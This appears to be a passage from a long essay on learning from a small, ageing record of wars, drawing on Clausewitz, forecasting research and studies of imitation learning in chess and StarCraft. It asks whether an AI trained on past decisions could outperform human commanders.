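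The contest continued in 2026. As drones became harder to jam, Ukraine turned to cheap interceptor drones that destroy them. Russia then began fitting jammers to some of its long-range Shahed drones to protect them from the interceptors, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*. A company can also suddenly make a method unusable. When SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite internet on 1 February, Russian forces became less able to hit distant supply routes. The Institute for the Study of War reported that they were already looking for substitutes.

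If a method of jamming loses half its value every two months, a manual that takes a year to write will have less than 2% of the value it would have had at the start. But a short half-life matters less when there are many trials. Molloy reports that Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. With a two-month half-life, the formula above makes that record equivalent to over half a million current flights. The true figure is much lower, since thousands of drones may meet the same jammers on the same day, but it is still far more than 15. Drone pilots can therefore learn a great deal from experience even though most of it soon goes out of date, while a government deciding whether to go to war has few cases to learn from, even if each one stays relevant for decades.

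### Lessons that last

Some patterns have held for as long as anyone has kept records. States mostly fight their neighbours, because most armies can't reach anyone else. Braumoeller had to account for distance and military power before he could count the opportunities for war in an earlier study described in Mershon Center's *Is War Really Disappearing?*. Fear of a strong state has also long pushed other states into alliances. Finland and Sweden stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War but joined after Russia invaded Ukraine.

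Lessons like these last because they remain true when everyone knows them. An army whose officers have studied supply lines still needs food and fuel. But the lessons give little advantage, because the enemy's officers have studied them too. They are also vague about timing. Most neighbours are at peace in most years, and a leader may know that a threatened country will look for allies without knowing whether it will find them in time.

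The largest strategic decisions depend most on questions such as whether an army will fight, an ally will keep its promise, or the public will put up with a long war. The answers can change within a few years, and wars are too rare to keep them up to date. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine with almost no resistance. In 2022 Russia's leaders seem to have expected another quick collapse, but Ukraine had spent the previous eight years rebuilding its army and fighting in the Donbas.

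With a half-life of 20 years, the Crimean case would still have had about three-quarters of its original relevance in 2022. The formula's smooth decay is therefore misleading for individual lessons, which can stay true for years and then suddenly fail. A planner does better to ask why a method worked and whether those conditions still hold. In 2014 Ukraine had a new and disorganised government, and its troops in Crimea were cut off. Neither was true of the country as a whole in 2022, and a careful reader could have learned this from public sources before the invasion.

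An AI might be very good at this kind of checking, because it could keep track of far more conditions than a human staff. It would have less evidence to draw on if AI itself changed how wars are fought. Kostiuk and colleagues found that in Ukraine AI has mostly sped up analysis and helped drones find their targets, while people have kept control of decisions to kill. No recorded war has had an AI commanding either side, so all the historical evidence about bluffing, exhaustion and surrender comes from contests between human leaders.

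## Does studying historical cases make better commanders and diplomats?

Human strategists have always worked from a small and ageing record. Most officers see one or two wars in a career, usually in junior posts, and few presidents face more than one crisis that could lead to a major war. Armies and foreign ministries try to make up for this by teaching history. If that teaching works, a capable learner can gain a lot from a few cases.

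### Clausewitz's critical analysis

The classic method comes from Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon. In *On War*, he divides the critical study of a campaign into three steps. The critic first establishes the doubtful facts, then traces effects back to their causes, and finally evaluates the means the commander chose. Clausewitz adds that nobody may condemn a decision without naming a better one, so the last step requires the critic to work out what else the commander could have done.

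In July 1796 Napoleon was besieging Mantua, in northern Italy, when an Austrian army came to relieve it. He gave up the siege, abandoned his heavy guns and beat the Austrian columns one at a time. Military writers admired this without reservation, but Clausewitz points out that Mantua had been about to fall and then held out for another six months. He argues that Napoleon could have stayed and fortified his lines around the town, where his 40,000 infantry would have had little to fear from 50,000 attackers. Armies had often done this successfully in the time of Louis XIV, but the method had gone out of fashion and critics no longer considered it.

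Clausewitz also judges a single move at several levels. In 1797 Napoleon drove an Austrian army back and followed it over the Alps. The advance worked as a way of beating that army. To the government in Paris it looked reckless, because the French armies on the Rhine could not move for six weeks and Austria could have used the time to send troops against him. But Austria had no reserves in front of Vienna, so the advance might frighten its government into making peace. Whether Napoleon was right therefore depended on how easily the Austrians would lose heart.

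Analysing a historical case thoroughly takes a long time, but Clausewitz held that one such case teaches more than ten superficial ones. He argued that if someone lists a dozen battles lost by armies that attacked in separate columns, someone else can list a dozen that such armies won. Anyone who blames the columns has to show how they contributed to each defeat.

He admitted that this often fails. Commanders hide their motives or never record them, and where the causes are unknown he wanted the critic to stop without drawing a lesson. He took less seriously the problem with the third step, which is that nobody can test its conclusions. He was convinced, for example, that Napoleon could have reversed the course of the 1814 campaign by pursuing one beaten opponent, Blücher, to the Rhine instead of turning to attack another. He gave four sensible reasons, but two able critics could follow his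 method perfectly and still disagree about 1814.

### Staff rides and checks on analogies

A staff ride takes officers to the site of an old battle. The Prussian general staff rode through the countryside to practise imaginary campaigns, and the US Army adapted the idea to study real ones. In 1906 Major Eben Swift took twelve students from Fort Leavenworth to Georgia to study the Atlanta campaign of 1864. In the modern version, the officers first read about the campaign, and each may take the part of one commander. They then walk the ground in the order of events, stop where someone made an important decision, and discuss what that person knew and could see at the time. Afterwards they talk about which lessons still apply.

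Visiting a battlefield is a good defence against hindsight, which Clausewitz thought no critic could escape completely. Students can often still see the terrain that limited a commander's view, such as a hill that hid the enemy in 1864. But they know who won, and they have still studied only one campaign.

Diplomats and presidents more often use history under time pressure, when a new crisis reminds them of an old one. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard, gave them a procedure for checking such analogies. One of their examples is the 1976 swine flu scare, when a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died and health officials thought of the 1918 pandemic.

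The decision-maker first sorts what he believes into what is known, what is unclear and what he presumes. In 1976, officials knew that a flu virus had infected soldiers at one base. It was unclear whether it would spread, and they presumed that it might be as deadly as the flu of 1918. The decision-maker then lists the similarities and differences between the two cases. For example, doctors in 1976 had antibiotics for the pneumonia that killed many flu patients in 1918. Next he traces the history of the issue from its beginning. Finally, he asks what odds he would give on each presumption and what new evidence would change his mind. Russell Alexander, a doctor on the government's advisory panel, asked that last question in 1976, but his colleagues did not pursue it. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the epidemic did not occur.

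Neustadt and May hoped for only a marginal improvement in decisions. They support their procedure with stories of choices that went well or badly, but these stories can't show how often the procedure would have helped.

### Near-misses and imagined histories

Clausewitz's critic and an officer on a staff ride both try to learn more from a single event. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organisations do this. They can experience the event more richly, by recording more detail and interpreting it from more points of view. They can also simulate experience, by treating near-misses and events that never happened as further cases.

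Near-misses can help because they are much more common than disasters. If accidents happen independently, the typical error in an estimated accident rate is about 1/√k of the rate, where k is the number of accidents. An air force that has had three mid-air collisions can estimate its collision rate with an error of about 58%. If it has also recorded 30 near-collisions, it can estimate their rate with an error of about 18%. It would find out much sooner whether a new procedure had made flying safer, as long as the procedure did not change the ratio of collisions to near-collisions.

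A near-miss can also support opposite conclusions. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. One reader will conclude that the system almost started a nuclear war, and another that the human check on it worked. March and his co-authors noticed the same ambiguity in near-collisions between aircraft.

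Imagined histories are weaker evidence than near-misses. A war game or thought experiment can reveal an option that everyone had overlooked, as Clausewitz's did for Mantua, but its outcome depends on what its designers already believe about war. Repeating it would not correct a mistaken belief. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* warns in its abstract that these methods do not guarantee valid knowledge or better performance.

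Even outside war, it is hard to measure whether organisations learn from rare failures. Madsen and Desai's 2010 study found that satellite launches became more likely to succeed as earlier failures accumulated. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applied improved statistical methods to liver transplants and found no direct evidence of such learning.

### Comparing two cases

Negotiation is easier to study because researchers can give many people the same problem. Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (2003), in *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, tested whether people learn more from two cases when they compare them. They trained 270 business students and sales managers to use contingent contracts, whose terms depend on an uncertain future event. For example, a city and a power company that disagree about future oil prices can tie the price of electricity to the price of oil.

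Participants worked in pairs and had about 20 minutes to read two short cases, one about a shipment of goods and the other about two brothers who had inherited a farm. Both disputes ended in a contingent contract. Some pairs analysed the cases one at a time, while others had to describe the parallels between them. Everyone then had up to an hour for a new negotiation in which a contingent contract would benefit both sides.

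| Training | Negotiations that produced a contingent contract | Average joint value |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the two cases | 24 of 60 (40%) | $4.76 million |
| Analysed them separately | 8 of 37 (22%) | $4.28 million |
| No training | 50 of 213 (23%) | $4.19 million |

Participants who read the cases separately did no better than those who had read nothing. Their written answers help to explain why. Only 32% of them described at least part of the common principle, compared with 55% of those who compared the cases. The difference in contracts was 18 points, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 37. Loewenstein and colleagues had found a larger difference, 58% against 24%, in earlier experiments with people who studied alone. In *Learning and transfer*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson also found that people used the principle more often when they had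 more help comparing the cases.

Military academies and business schools that teach one famous case at a time should have students compare cases. A student who never does so may remember the siege of Mantua in detail but fail to think of it when it would help.

However, the experimenters knew that a contingent contract was the right answer, and they chose two cases that illustrated it. Comparing the cases made the principle easier to use but did not test whether it was true. An American official in 1965 who compared Hitler's demands at Munich with the invasion of South Korea would have found an equally clear principle, that aggressors must be stopped early, and would have been more willing to apply it to Vietnam.

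### Korea as a guide to Vietnam

Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) uses declassified documents and interviews to study how American officials drew on history when they escalated the Vietnam War in 1965. Khong argues that they relied on analogies to decide what kind of war they faced, how much was at stake and what to do, and to judge each option's chances of success, morality and risks.

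The Korean War was especially influential. It suggested that the United States had to resist a communist attack from the north and could succeed. It also suggested that the United States should limit its escalation, because China had joined that war when American troops approached its border. In Khong's account, these lessons explain why President Johnson rejected both withdrawal and the heavier bombing that some of his military advisers wanted.

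Sceptics suspect that leaders make up their minds first and find a historical parallel afterwards. Khong answers that officials used the same analogies in private, where they had less need to persuade the public. He adds that the analogy with Korea explains the particular option they chose in Vietnam as well as their decision to fight there.

In October 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, listed the differences between Korea and Vietnam, much as Neustadt and May later recommended. South Korea had a stable government, a United Nations mandate and an open invasion to repel, while South Vietnam had a weak government and was fighting an insurgency. Ball thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide. The following June, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent President Johnson a memo concluding that America's position was very different from France's. Both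 men looked carefully at the differences, and each used them to reject the analogy that counted against the policy he favored.

Khong's evidence comes from a few decisions in one war that ended badly, so it can't show how often analogies mislead or what officials who knew less history would have done. Fear of a backlash at home might have led Johnson to escalate anyway. The memory of Korea may even have prevented another ground war with China. China sent air-defence and engineering troops to North Vietnam, but its army never fought American forces on the ground.

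### Can experts learn to forecast?

Someone who has learned the right lessons from history should be better at predicting what happens next. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this in a study he began in the 1980s and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics to put probabilities on future events, and collected more than 80,000 estimates. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as more, less or about the same amount of political freedom in a country.

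On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave every outcome the same odds, and worse than simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than experts from other fields, and years of experience made little difference. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory, but worse than the best statistical methods.

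In Tetlock's results, the simple rules predicted better than assigning equal odds to every outcome, so the events were partly predictable, but the experts' knowledge didn't help them predict better than the rules. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, therefore go too far when they conclude from these results that long-term political forecasting is impossible.

Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which had more encouraging results in four forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the project randomly assigned volunteers to no training or to a course that took less than an hour. The course taught people to begin with how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates and adjust their forecasts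 as evidence came in. Each year the volunteers chose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a given date.

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score,

B = Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where *pᵢ* is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. The project averaged the score over every day a question was open.

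In the first year, training in probability improved the average score by 10%, and a different course on imagining scenarios improved it by 11%. The improvements in the next three years were 12%, 6% and 7%. In the best year, the score improved from 0.39 to 0.34. For yes-or-no questions, this is like always giving the outcome that happened a 59% probability instead of 56%. The gain is small, though large for an hour's work, and random assignment makes the evidence for it much more convincing than most evidence about teaching strategy.

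In the third year the project added lessons on politics, such as identifying the most powerful people and learning how institutions behave. In the fourth, it asked trained forecasters which principles they had used. Those who mentioned comparison classes (groups of similar past events) were more accurate, while the political principles had no clear association with accuracy. These results suggest that counting many roughly similar cases may be more useful than explaining one case well, which is nearly the opposite of Clausewitz's advice. They don't show that political knowledge is useless, because forecasters chose which principles to mention and some principles may suit easier questions.

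Taking part in an earlier year did not significantly improve accuracy. In most years, people who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate, perhaps because they were more diligent to begin with. A study led by Mellers found that, in the first two years, working in teams improved accuracy, as did putting the best forecasters together. The project called these people superforecasters and chose them each year from the top 2%.

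These tournaments, which researchers now also use to test language models, asked about events that the forecasters could not influence and that would mostly be settled within months. But a commander needs to know how an enemy would respond to each of several plans, even though he will carry out only one.

### When is a commander's intuition worth trusting?

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied experts who make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree about intuition but agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a long time to learn those signs with quick, clear feedback.

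Klein found that fire officers rarely compare options. An experienced officer recognises the kind of fire, thinks of one plan, imagines carrying it out and changes it only if something seems likely to go wrong. This works because the officer has seen many fires and found out quickly which buildings collapsed.

Kahneman and Klein group war with poker as activities in which luck matters but the best moves reliably improve the chances of success. This seems right for much of tactics. But a poker player can play thousands of hands a month, while a general may command in only one campaign, so generals often get too little practice to learn which moves are best. Feedback is also slow for the largest decisions. President Johnson's advisers could tell within hours whether an air strike in Vietnam had hit its target, but it took years to tell whether escalation was working.

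Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein tell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was proud of predicting which patients would get typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them. A government that treats a neighbour as an enemy can make the same mistake, because the neighbour may arm itself in response and seem to prove the government right.

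Most professionals are skilled at only some parts of their work, and they often can't tell which. Napoleon had fought dozens of battles by 1812 and was very good at them, but he had much less practice at predicting when a beaten ruler would make peace. Clausewitz notes that Napoleon judged this correctly in 1805, 1807 and 1809, then marched to Moscow and found that Tsar Alexander would not negotiate. Someone guessing with even odds would get the first three right one time in eight.

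Confidence doesn't reliably show which kind of judgment someone is making. As a psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well in combat. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

### Do staff colleges win wars?

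It would be hard to show that staff colleges, where officers study past campaigns before taking senior posts, help win wars. Armies send their most promising officers, who might have done better than their colleagues anyway. A country with a good staff college probably also has good equipment and a competent government. If both sides educate their generals well, the benefits may cancel out.

Where an army admitted officers to a course by examination, researchers could use a natural experiment, comparing those who just passed with those who just failed. They would probably have too few battles to detect a modest effect, because few officers near the pass mark would ever have commanded in one. If graduates won 55% of their battles and the others won 50%, researchers would need about 1,560 battles led by each group to detect the difference reliably, by the formula used earlier for comparing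 strategies.

The German general staff took military history as seriously as any army has, and its record can support either answer. Germany's armies won quickly in 1866 and 1870, then lost two world wars. Alfred von Schlieffen, who led the staff until the end of 1905, spent much of his retirement writing about Cannae, where Hannibal surrounded and destroyed a larger Roman army in 216 BC, though he later lost the war. Clausewitz had called ancient wars the least useful to study, because so much had changed and so few details survived. Historians disagree about how far Cannae shaped the German plan of 1914, which failed to envelop the French army.

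Studying war may also leave officers too attached to what they learned. Murray (2009), in *Military Adaptation in War*, finds that most armies try to impose their prewar ideas on the war they are fighting and adapt only after great losses.

Training that lets people practise has a clearer record in war. From 1965 to 1968, US Navy pilots over North Vietnam shot down between two and three aircraft for each one they lost in air combat. In 1969 the Navy opened the school now known as Top Gun, where pilots fought repeated mock battles against skilled instructors who imitated North Vietnamese tactics, and heard about their mistakes the same day. When air combat resumed, the Navy's ratio rose to about twelve to one, while the Air Force, which had not changed its training in the same way, stayed at about two to one. The Navy had also improved its missiles, and it lost so few aircraft in the later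 period that the exact ratio means little.

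## Can a system that imitates recorded decisions outdo the people who made them?

Navy pilots improved by practising, but nobody can practise a whole war. An AI could instead use imitation learning to copy the decisions of people who have fought one. But it seems that a system that learns only to do what past commanders did could at best equal them.

A system that learns from the recorded decisions of many people (its demonstrators) can sometimes avoid most of their mistakes, because people make different mistakes on different days. If every demonstrator made the same mistakes every time, the system could not outdo them.

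### What a vote can correct

Suppose five officers have to choose between two routes, and each picks the better one 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

With 25 officers, the majority is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 officers about 98%, although no officer has become better at choosing routes. If each officer were right only 40% of the time, a vote among five would be right 32% of the time, and larger groups would do even worse.

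Now suppose that in 30% of cases the worse route looks so inviting that every officer picks it, and that in the other cases each officer is independently right 86% of the time. Each officer is still right about 60% of the time overall, and a vote among five is still right about 68% of the time. But a vote among a thousand would be right only 70% of the time, because voting can't correct a mistake that everyone makes.

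### Chess programs that outplay the people they copy

Imitating recorded decisions can have the same effect as this kind of vote, without anyone counting votes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Transcendence*, using games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained small language models to predict the next character in a game's written record. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500, which is roughly the average rating. The training data didn't include the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

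Such a model gives a probability to each possible move. At a temperature of 1, it picks moves with those probabilities, so if 20% of players blunder in a position, it blunders there about 20% of the time. A lower temperature τ favours the likelier moves, because the model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to add up to one. If 60% of players choose a good move and 40% a bad one, the model picks the good move 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 98% of the time at 0.1. Close to zero, it almost always plays the most popular move, as if the players had voted.

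Zhang and colleagues measured each model's strength in 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three levels of difficulty. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. The first model was therefore about 500 rating points above the best players it learned from, and a player with that lead normally scores about 95% of the possible points. At a temperature of 1, neither model outperformed the players it learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not clearly outperform them at any temperature.

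Zhang and Malach (2024) report in a blog post that an earlier program called Maia 1 inspired the work. Maia 1 learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and also plays at about 1500.

The mathematics shows why temperature matters. Let fᵢ(y|x) be the probability that player *i* chooses move *y* in position *x*. A perfect imitator of *k* equally common players learns their average,

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

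At a temperature of 1, the imitator's expected result is the average of the players' expected results, so it can't be better than the best player's. The objection about copies is therefore correct in this case. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the imitator beats every player at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing the most popular move would beat every player.

An example adapted from Zhang and Malach shows how this can happen. Two players each find the good move 40% of the time and otherwise make a particular blunder, which is different for each player. Across both players, the good move is played 40% of the time and each blunder 30%. At a low temperature, the imitator picks the most common move, so it plays the good move every time, although both players usually get it wrong. If they had favoured the same blunder, the imitator would have made it every time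 and done worse than either of them.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues studied 100 games played by the model trained on the weakest players' games. Lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the way weak players lose, which is by playing reasonably for a while and then making one terrible move that most players at their level would have avoided.

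The model trained on players rated up to 1500 probably failed to improve because the players it learned from were less varied. In positions that came up often enough to compare, players' choices differed less as the rating limit rose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Players rated 2000 know things that players rated 1500 don't, and a vote can't supply knowledge that none of the voters have. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only three models.

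### Copying stronger players

Training an imitator on better players doesn't always make it play better. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a chess model on games by strong Lichess players, then made 14 versions of it, each trained further on the games of one great player, such as Garry Kasparov or Hikaru Nakamura. Thirteen of the 14 became better at predicting their player's moves, but none became clearly stronger. The original model scored 1890 on a scale set by the Stockfish engine, and all the versions stayed within about 40 points of that. The Nakamura version changed the most, dropping to 1850.

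These numbers aren't comparable with human ratings, but the great players are much stronger than most of the people the original model learned from, and their strength did not carry over. This is probably because a grandmaster works out what would follow before choosing a move, while the model has to choose without looking ahead. It can learn which moves Nakamura tends to play but can't do the calculation behind them. A system that learned from Napoleon's orders might have the same problem. His letters and staff papers would help if they explained his reasons, but many commanders left little record of theirs.

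A DeepMind chess model reached grandmaster level without looking ahead, but it learned from the chess engine Stockfish rather than from human decisions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called ChessBench from ten million human games, using the games only as a source of positions. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates, and the model learned to predict them. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess.

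The chess model learned by imitating Stockfish, an engine that was already superhuman, and it ended up weaker than Stockfish. In a tournament between programs, it finished 412 Elo points behind the version that had taught it, a gap at which a player should expect to score about 9% of the points. The model is therefore weak evidence that imitation can produce superhuman skill, though it is sometimes cited for that claim. War has no equivalent of Stockfish that could take ten million historical positions and estimate how likely each possible order was to succeed.

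Choosing the most popular move also rules out good ideas that few people have. AlphaGo surprised Lee Sedol in the second game of their 2016 match with a move that it estimated a human would play about one time in ten thousand. Commentators at first wondered if it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. A program that imitated human experts at a low temperature would almost never have played that move. Zhang and colleagues say that their results show only the removal of errors and give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

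### Combining what different people know

A group can also do better than its best member when its members know different things. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using facts about invented people and places so their models could not already know the answers. In one experiment, 100 simulated experts each knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Few experts knew any given answer, but the wrong answers were so scattered that the right one was usually the most common.

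When people share a misconception, a model can still do well if it learns mostly from those who know better. Abreu and colleagues gave each simulated expert a few areas of expertise and varied how far the experts kept to them. With enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew, the model was almost perfect, even though each expert knew only 1% of the facts. For two experts, *a* and *b*, the model can beat both only if

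E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here *r* is how well each expert does on a question, *g* is each expert's share of the writing on that question, and E is the average over all questions. So the expert who is better on a question must also tend to write more about it.

Some questions required combining two facts when no single expert knew both. The model got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for a simple rule based on which words tended to appear together. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. Combining facts this way could give an AI an advantage over human planners, because few people know both how quickly a port's cranes can unload tanks and how its dockworkers' union is likely to react to an invasion.

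Chess again gives a more realistic test. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, trained ten small models, each on the games of a different grandmaster, and joined the best five into one program that chose which two to rely on at each step. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, the best single imitator scored about 66% of the points and the combined program about 69%. The combined program also did better than programs whose parts had learned from random mixtures of the same games, so the differences between the grandmasters helped.

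But the combined program beat only the imitators. The grandmasters themselves would win nearly every game against Stockfish's weakest level. The imitators sometimes lost by making illegal moves, and preventing this raised the scores of the five best by 11 to 15 points.

A group's combined judgment can also be worse than that of its best member when that member is much better than the others. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) compared groups of language models with their individual members. In three of its four studies, the group failed to beat a member that was consistently better, and in the study on forecasting, Google's Gemini was more accurate alone than the group. If a government knew which of its advisers was best, it would do better to follow that one than to average all of them, but the election forecasts showed that finding out can take decades of results.

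### Learning from results in an old record

Plain imitation copies decisions whether or not they worked. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed record of actions and results to learn which actions lead to good outcomes, without new trials. It can sometimes find a strategy better than any in the record by joining the good parts of different episodes.

Suppose an invading army has to cross a river and then take a city. Crossing at night succeeds 80% of the time, and crossing by day 40%. Once the army is across, an assault takes the city 30% of the time and a siege 70%. In the record, every army that crossed at night then tried an assault, and that plan as a whole succeeded only 24% of the time. Every army that crossed by day began a siege, and that plan succeeded 28% of the time. An imitator would copy one of these plans. A system that learned from the results of each stage could combine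 the night crossing with the siege and succeed 56% of the time, although no army in the record had tried it.

This works only if the armies were in the same situation once they had crossed. If the armies that crossed at night lost their heavy guns and supplies on the way, a siege might fail. The record contains no sieges by armies that crossed at night, so it can't show whether this is a problem.

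Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, worked out when learning from results should beat imitation, which researchers also call behavioural cloning. Their answer depends on how well the record covers the best strategy. Let d*(s,a) be how often the best strategy would be in situation *s* and take action *a*, and μ(s,a) how often that combination appears in the record. The coverage number C* is the smallest number for which

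d*(s,a) / μ(s,a) ≤ C*

in every case. If the best strategy takes some action 10% of the time and it makes up 1% of the record, C* is at least 10. If the action never appears, no finite C* exists and the guarantee fails.

Kumar and colleagues then put limits on how far each method falls short of the best strategy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limits are

imitation: (C* − 1)H + SH/N

offline reinforcement learning: √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N

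where *S* is the number of possible situations, *H* is roughly how many steps ahead matter, and *N* is the number of recorded steps. A larger record shrinks every part of these formulas except (C* − 1)H, which remains because a perfect copy of flawed decisions is still flawed. With enough data, offline reinforcement learning can approach the best strategy. If the demonstrators were already perfect, learning from results has no guaranteed advantage.

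Kumar and colleagues also found that practical offline methods could beat imitation in mazes, robot control and Atari games, especially when success depended on many steps. But "enough data" means a lot of data relative to the number of possible situations. The method they analysed also lowers its estimate of the value of any action that appears only rarely, because a few lucky results could make that action look much better than it is. This keeps the system close to what people have already done.

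### How much did results add in Go and StarCraft?

The original AlphaGo, from 2016, began with a neural network trained to predict human experts' moves in about 30 million positions. Its developers then trained a copy of this network through games against earlier versions of itself. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only on human moves.

DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to play StarCraft II by imitating recorded human games. In this video game, players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map they can only partly see. Imitation alone made AlphaStar better than about 84% of ranked human players, and further training against other versions of itself made it better than 99.8%. It still relied on what it had learned from the human games, because random play would rarely have found a workable strategy in such a complicated game.

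These gains came from playing new games, which isn't possible for war. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) asked in *AlphaStar Unplugged* how much a system could gain from old games alone. They used 1.4 million games by the top 22% of human players, more than 30 years of play, and the result of each game. Their best program won 90% of its games against AlphaStar's earlier imitation agent. Part of this advantage may have come from an improved network design rather than from learning from the games' results.

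The successful programs first learned what human players usually do and how likely a player is to win from each position, then used those estimates to improve on the usual decisions. Mathieu and colleagues also gave their programs each player's rating as an input during training. They could then set the rating to the highest value during play, so that the programs imitated the strongest players in the record.

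Many other offline methods did worse than plain imitation. Some had been among the best on smaller tests, but in StarCraft they sometimes failed to win a single game against the weakest opponent. A likely reason is that even millions of games leave nearly all possible actions untried, since a StarCraft player has about 10²⁶ to choose from at each step, compared with 18 in an Atari game.

### Does predicting text take more skill than writing it?

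Language models learn from written accounts as well as from records of moves. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that this training keeps rewarding skill after a model reaches human level. Anyone with a calculator can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. A model that has to predict the primes from the product must factor it, which is far harder. A scientist can run an experiment and report the result, but a model that predicts the report has to work out the result in advance. An actress who can predict exactly which mistakes a person will make isn't necessarily prone to them herself.

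Histories of war often describe a plan of attack and then its outcome. The historian can look up the outcome, but a model learning to predict the text may have to judge the plan. Training on such books therefore gives a model some practice at assessing plans, which it wouldn't get from copying commanders' orders. However, historians already know the outcome when they write, and they dwell on the warnings before a disaster, so a model can often predict defeat from the tone. It can also remember the results of famous battles.

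Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that training can reward a skill the model can't learn, such as factoring very large numbers. One reader also disputed Yudkowsky's claim that predicting text is harder than being human, because human brains also predict what they will see and hear, and nobody does that perfectly. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the post only to refute the idea that learning to imitate human text can't make an AI smarter than the text. That narrower claim seems right, but we can't infer from it how much smarter a model will become.

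A model may also be able to identify a mistake and still reproduce it. If someone asks it to continue the orders of a general who is about to blunder, the most accurate continuation includes the blunder. To get a better decision, people have to ask for one or train the model further to produce one. Developers now do a lot of this training, so the ability of a pure text predictor matters less than when Yudkowsky wrote the post.

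### Would this work for war?

Voting works in chess partly because so many people have faced similar positions, but Zhang and colleagues note that most positions in the middle of a game appear only once in their data. Their models handled these by learning what different positions have in common, which is easier when the pieces always move the same way. In war, one commander usually makes each major decision once, so there is nothing to average unless the system treats different wars as alike.

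There are more opinions than decisions, however. Before an invasion, dozens of staff officers may write down what they would do, and military schools have given many students the same map exercises. A system could learn from all these answers which plans were popular, and perhaps which ones the instructors liked, but not which would have won.

A system that copied what most officers would do would probably avoid many careless mistakes. At Balaclava in 1854, the British Light Brigade charged the wrong Russian guns because of a badly worded order. Most officers who could see both the order and the whole battlefield would have noticed the problem, so such a system would probably have avoided the charge. An AI commander that never got tired and never made an error that most officers would catch could be better than most human commanders, even if it had no original ideas.

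Shared mistakes are a bigger problem for war than for chess. Officers in the same army attend the same schools, read the same manuals and see the same intelligence. In 1914 most European general staffs had great faith in the offensive, and a system that copied their majority view would have favored attacking too. By the formula for correlated results, a thousand officers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as 3.3 independent ones.

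A model that learned from many countries and centuries would have a more varied set of people to imitate. Clausewitz found his alternative plan for Mantua in a method that had gone out of fashion, and such a model might often find other forgotten options. But older advice is more likely to be out of date, and a majority vote across the centuries would favour whatever people had written about most.

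Majorities also tend to reject surprising plans. In 1950 many senior American officers doubted Douglas MacArthur's plan to land at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines, because the harbor had extreme tides and narrow approaches. The landing succeeded, but a vote might well have prevented it. This suggests a system that imitates recorded decisions would be predictable, and an enemy with a copy of the same model could exploit that. Inchon doesn't show that commanders should ignore their staffs, because votes would also have prevented many gambles that failed.

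Combining specialists' knowledge seems more promising for the practical side of war than for its politics. Engineers generally write about engineering and doctors about medicine, so the people who write most about these subjects tend to know them well. In Tetlock's study, political specialists were no more accurate than non-specialists, and those the media consulted most tended to be less accurate than their colleagues. A model that gave more weight to whoever wrote most about a crisis could therefore favor less accurate judgments.

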